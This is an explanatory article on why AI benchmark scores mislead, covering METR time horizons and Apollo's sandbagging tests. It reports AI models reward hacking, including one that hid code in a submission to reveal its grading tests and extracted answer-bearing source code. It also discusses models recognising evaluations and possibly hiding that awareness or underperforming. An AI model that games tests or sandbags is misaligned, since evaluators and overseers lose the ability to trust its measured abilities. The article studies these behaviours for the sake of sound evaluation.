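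*How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's sources publicly describe the topic of each task, so a developer could lengthen a model's time horizon by training it on cybersecurity contests. This is a real weakness, but it isn't evidence that anyone has exploited it. In *The Evaluation Trap*, Kalaitzidis (2026) argues more broadly that once researchers treat success on a benchmark as the meaning of a capability, they will build models to fit the benchmark, and their idea of the capability will narrow to match. Kalaitzidis supports this with a close reading of one research proposal, not with measurements of models.

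The usual remedy is to keep some tasks secret. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) describes how Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, hides a second leaderboard until the contest ends. *NitiBench+* goes further by comparing 13 models' scores on its public and secret parts. The scores agreed to within 0.16 points, so a much larger gap in future would be hard to blame on question difficulty.

Secrecy has limits, however. A company that runs a model for outsiders can see the tasks they send, so METR tests open models only through providers that agree not to keep its data. Keeping tasks secret also doesn't stop a developer from training on similar ones. If this makes the model better at that kind of work in general, the higher score is deserved, but it misleads readers who take it as evidence of ability in other kinds of work.

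### When the model responds to the test

An instrument can disturb the air around it, but weather measurement has no equivalent of *reward hacking*, in which an AI model gets credit by exploiting a flaw in the task or the scoring instead of doing the work. Discounting such successes cut METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 from about 13 hours to about 6.

Results for GPT-5.6 Sol were even less certain. In one task, the model hid code in a trial submission to reveal the tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested in its ReAct scaffold, and calculated the time horizon in three ways:

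| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

A smaller example shows why no rule for scoring cheating is obviously right. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 30. Its score is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success and 62.5% if the evaluator leaves those tasks out. The model might have solved some of the 20 honestly if it couldn't have cheated, so its honest score could be anywhere from 50% to 70%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data on several of the long tasks that matter most. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder.

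METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals from other benchmark scores provided by OpenAI and from the general trend. OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

The error under a fixed protocol still varies between models, because some cheat more than others. METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the wording of a task can also affect how often a model cheats. The best available remedy is a laborious search for cheating. METR uses AI models, keywords and manual checks to find suspicious runs, which several people then review. Publishing the score under more than one scoring rule also shows readers how much it depends on that review.

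### Evaluation awareness and sandbagging

A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which evaluators call *evaluation awareness*. If it then does badly on purpose, or sandbags, its capability score will be too low. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI models, tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging. In one test, Apollo gave the model a reason to score below 50%. The model still answered 99.6% of the questions correctly, so its behaviour showed no sign of underperformance.

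The model's written reasoning made the result harder to interpret. According to the system card, OpenAI's safety report on the model, 52% of the samples in that condition showed moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). In some, the model identified the test as one for sandbagging or deception. The rate was 0% in the comparison condition, which gave the model no reason to do badly, and 22.1% across all of Apollo's tests.

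GPT-5.5's scores in that test were plainly not too low, but the model may have answered honestly only because it saw through the scenario. It might not answer honestly if it believed that a high score would have bad consequences. This problem is worse for tests of conduct than for tests of ability. Ivanov reports on an AI forum that Apollo cited strong evaluation awareness as a reason it could not properly assess the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6.

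Evaluators cannot treat a drop in remarks about being tested as good news on its own, a point Apollo made about GPT-5.6 Sol in a statement quoted by Forkast. A model that mentions tests less often may be less aware of them, or its awareness may be less visible. Forkast concludes that GPT-5.6 Sol has learned to keep its awareness to itself, but Apollo's statement does not go that far.

Comparing two conditions, as Apollo did, is the best check on behaviour. If a model fails questions when a high score would count against it but answers them correctly when nothing is at stake, it is probably holding back. OpenAI also gives Apollo and METR access to its models' reasoning where they need it to look for deception. Apollo Research (2026) notes that the EU Code requires developers to allow a safety margin for the limits of their tests, which is sensible when neither check can settle whether a model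 is holding back.

Evaluators with enough access can also train the model further. In an earlier set of experiments, *The Elicitation Game*, researchers tested how well this works on models they had deliberately given hidden abilities. On multiple-choice questions, prompting was enough to bring the abilities out, but steering, which alters a model's internal activity while it runs, was not. On a coding task, only further training recovered the most resistant model's ability. The researchers therefore recommend further training wherever possible.

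The researchers knew which abilities to look for because they had hidden them. With an ordinary model, an evaluator who sees the score rise after training cannot easily tell whether the training uncovered an ability or taught a new one. The experiments show that a low score obtained with prompts alone is weak evidence that an ability is missing, but they do not show that any commercial model hides what it can do.

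### What a precise score leaves out

A score's margin of error covers only the variation that the evaluator measured, so even in a fair and honest test, a small margin doesn't show that the score is the best the model can do. GPT-5.5's results on the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests, for example, were still improving at the largest token budgets.

A precise score can also look like a forecast of performance at work. METR (2026) warns readers against overestimating the precision of its time horizons and against treating them as such forecasts. The original interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from under 2 hours to over 20, and METR means that range literally. The time horizon is measured in human working time, not in how long a model can work unsupervised. Models are usually much faster than people at the tasks they complete.

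GPT-5 has a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, meaning that it succeeds on average at half of tasks of that length, but its chance of success varies from task to task. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The average would not help a manager whose work resembles the tasks it always failed.

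METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. They come with clear instructions and can be scored by a program, and the human completion times are closer to a new employee's than to those of someone who knows the project. When METR judged work as a whole instead of using automatic tests, performance dropped substantially. Other benchmarks have similar limits. CORE-Bench includes only research code that runs in under 45 minutes and requires particular results rather than a whole paper. Most problems in SWE-bench Verified would take an engineer less than an hour, according to Epoch AI, and all are in one programming language.

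The best remedy is to test the model on a sample of the work it will do, in the scaffold people will use.

### Checks for a reader

A reporting checklist helps only if the reader knows what to look for. These questions will catch most of the faults above:

- Is the conclusion about a model, or about a model in a particular scaffold? If the scaffolds differed, only the second kind of conclusion is safe.
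- Does the order of the models hold in at least one other scaffold that suits them?
- Who tuned the set-up, and did each model get the same amount of work?
- How many versions or runs did the developer try before choosing the one it published?
- Do the scores hold up on tasks that the developer has never seen?
- Did anyone read the successes for cheating and the failures for grading errors, and how much did the score change?
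- Is the lead larger than the difference between identical runs?
- Was the score still rising when the budget ran out?
- How closely do the tasks resemble the work that the reader has in mind?
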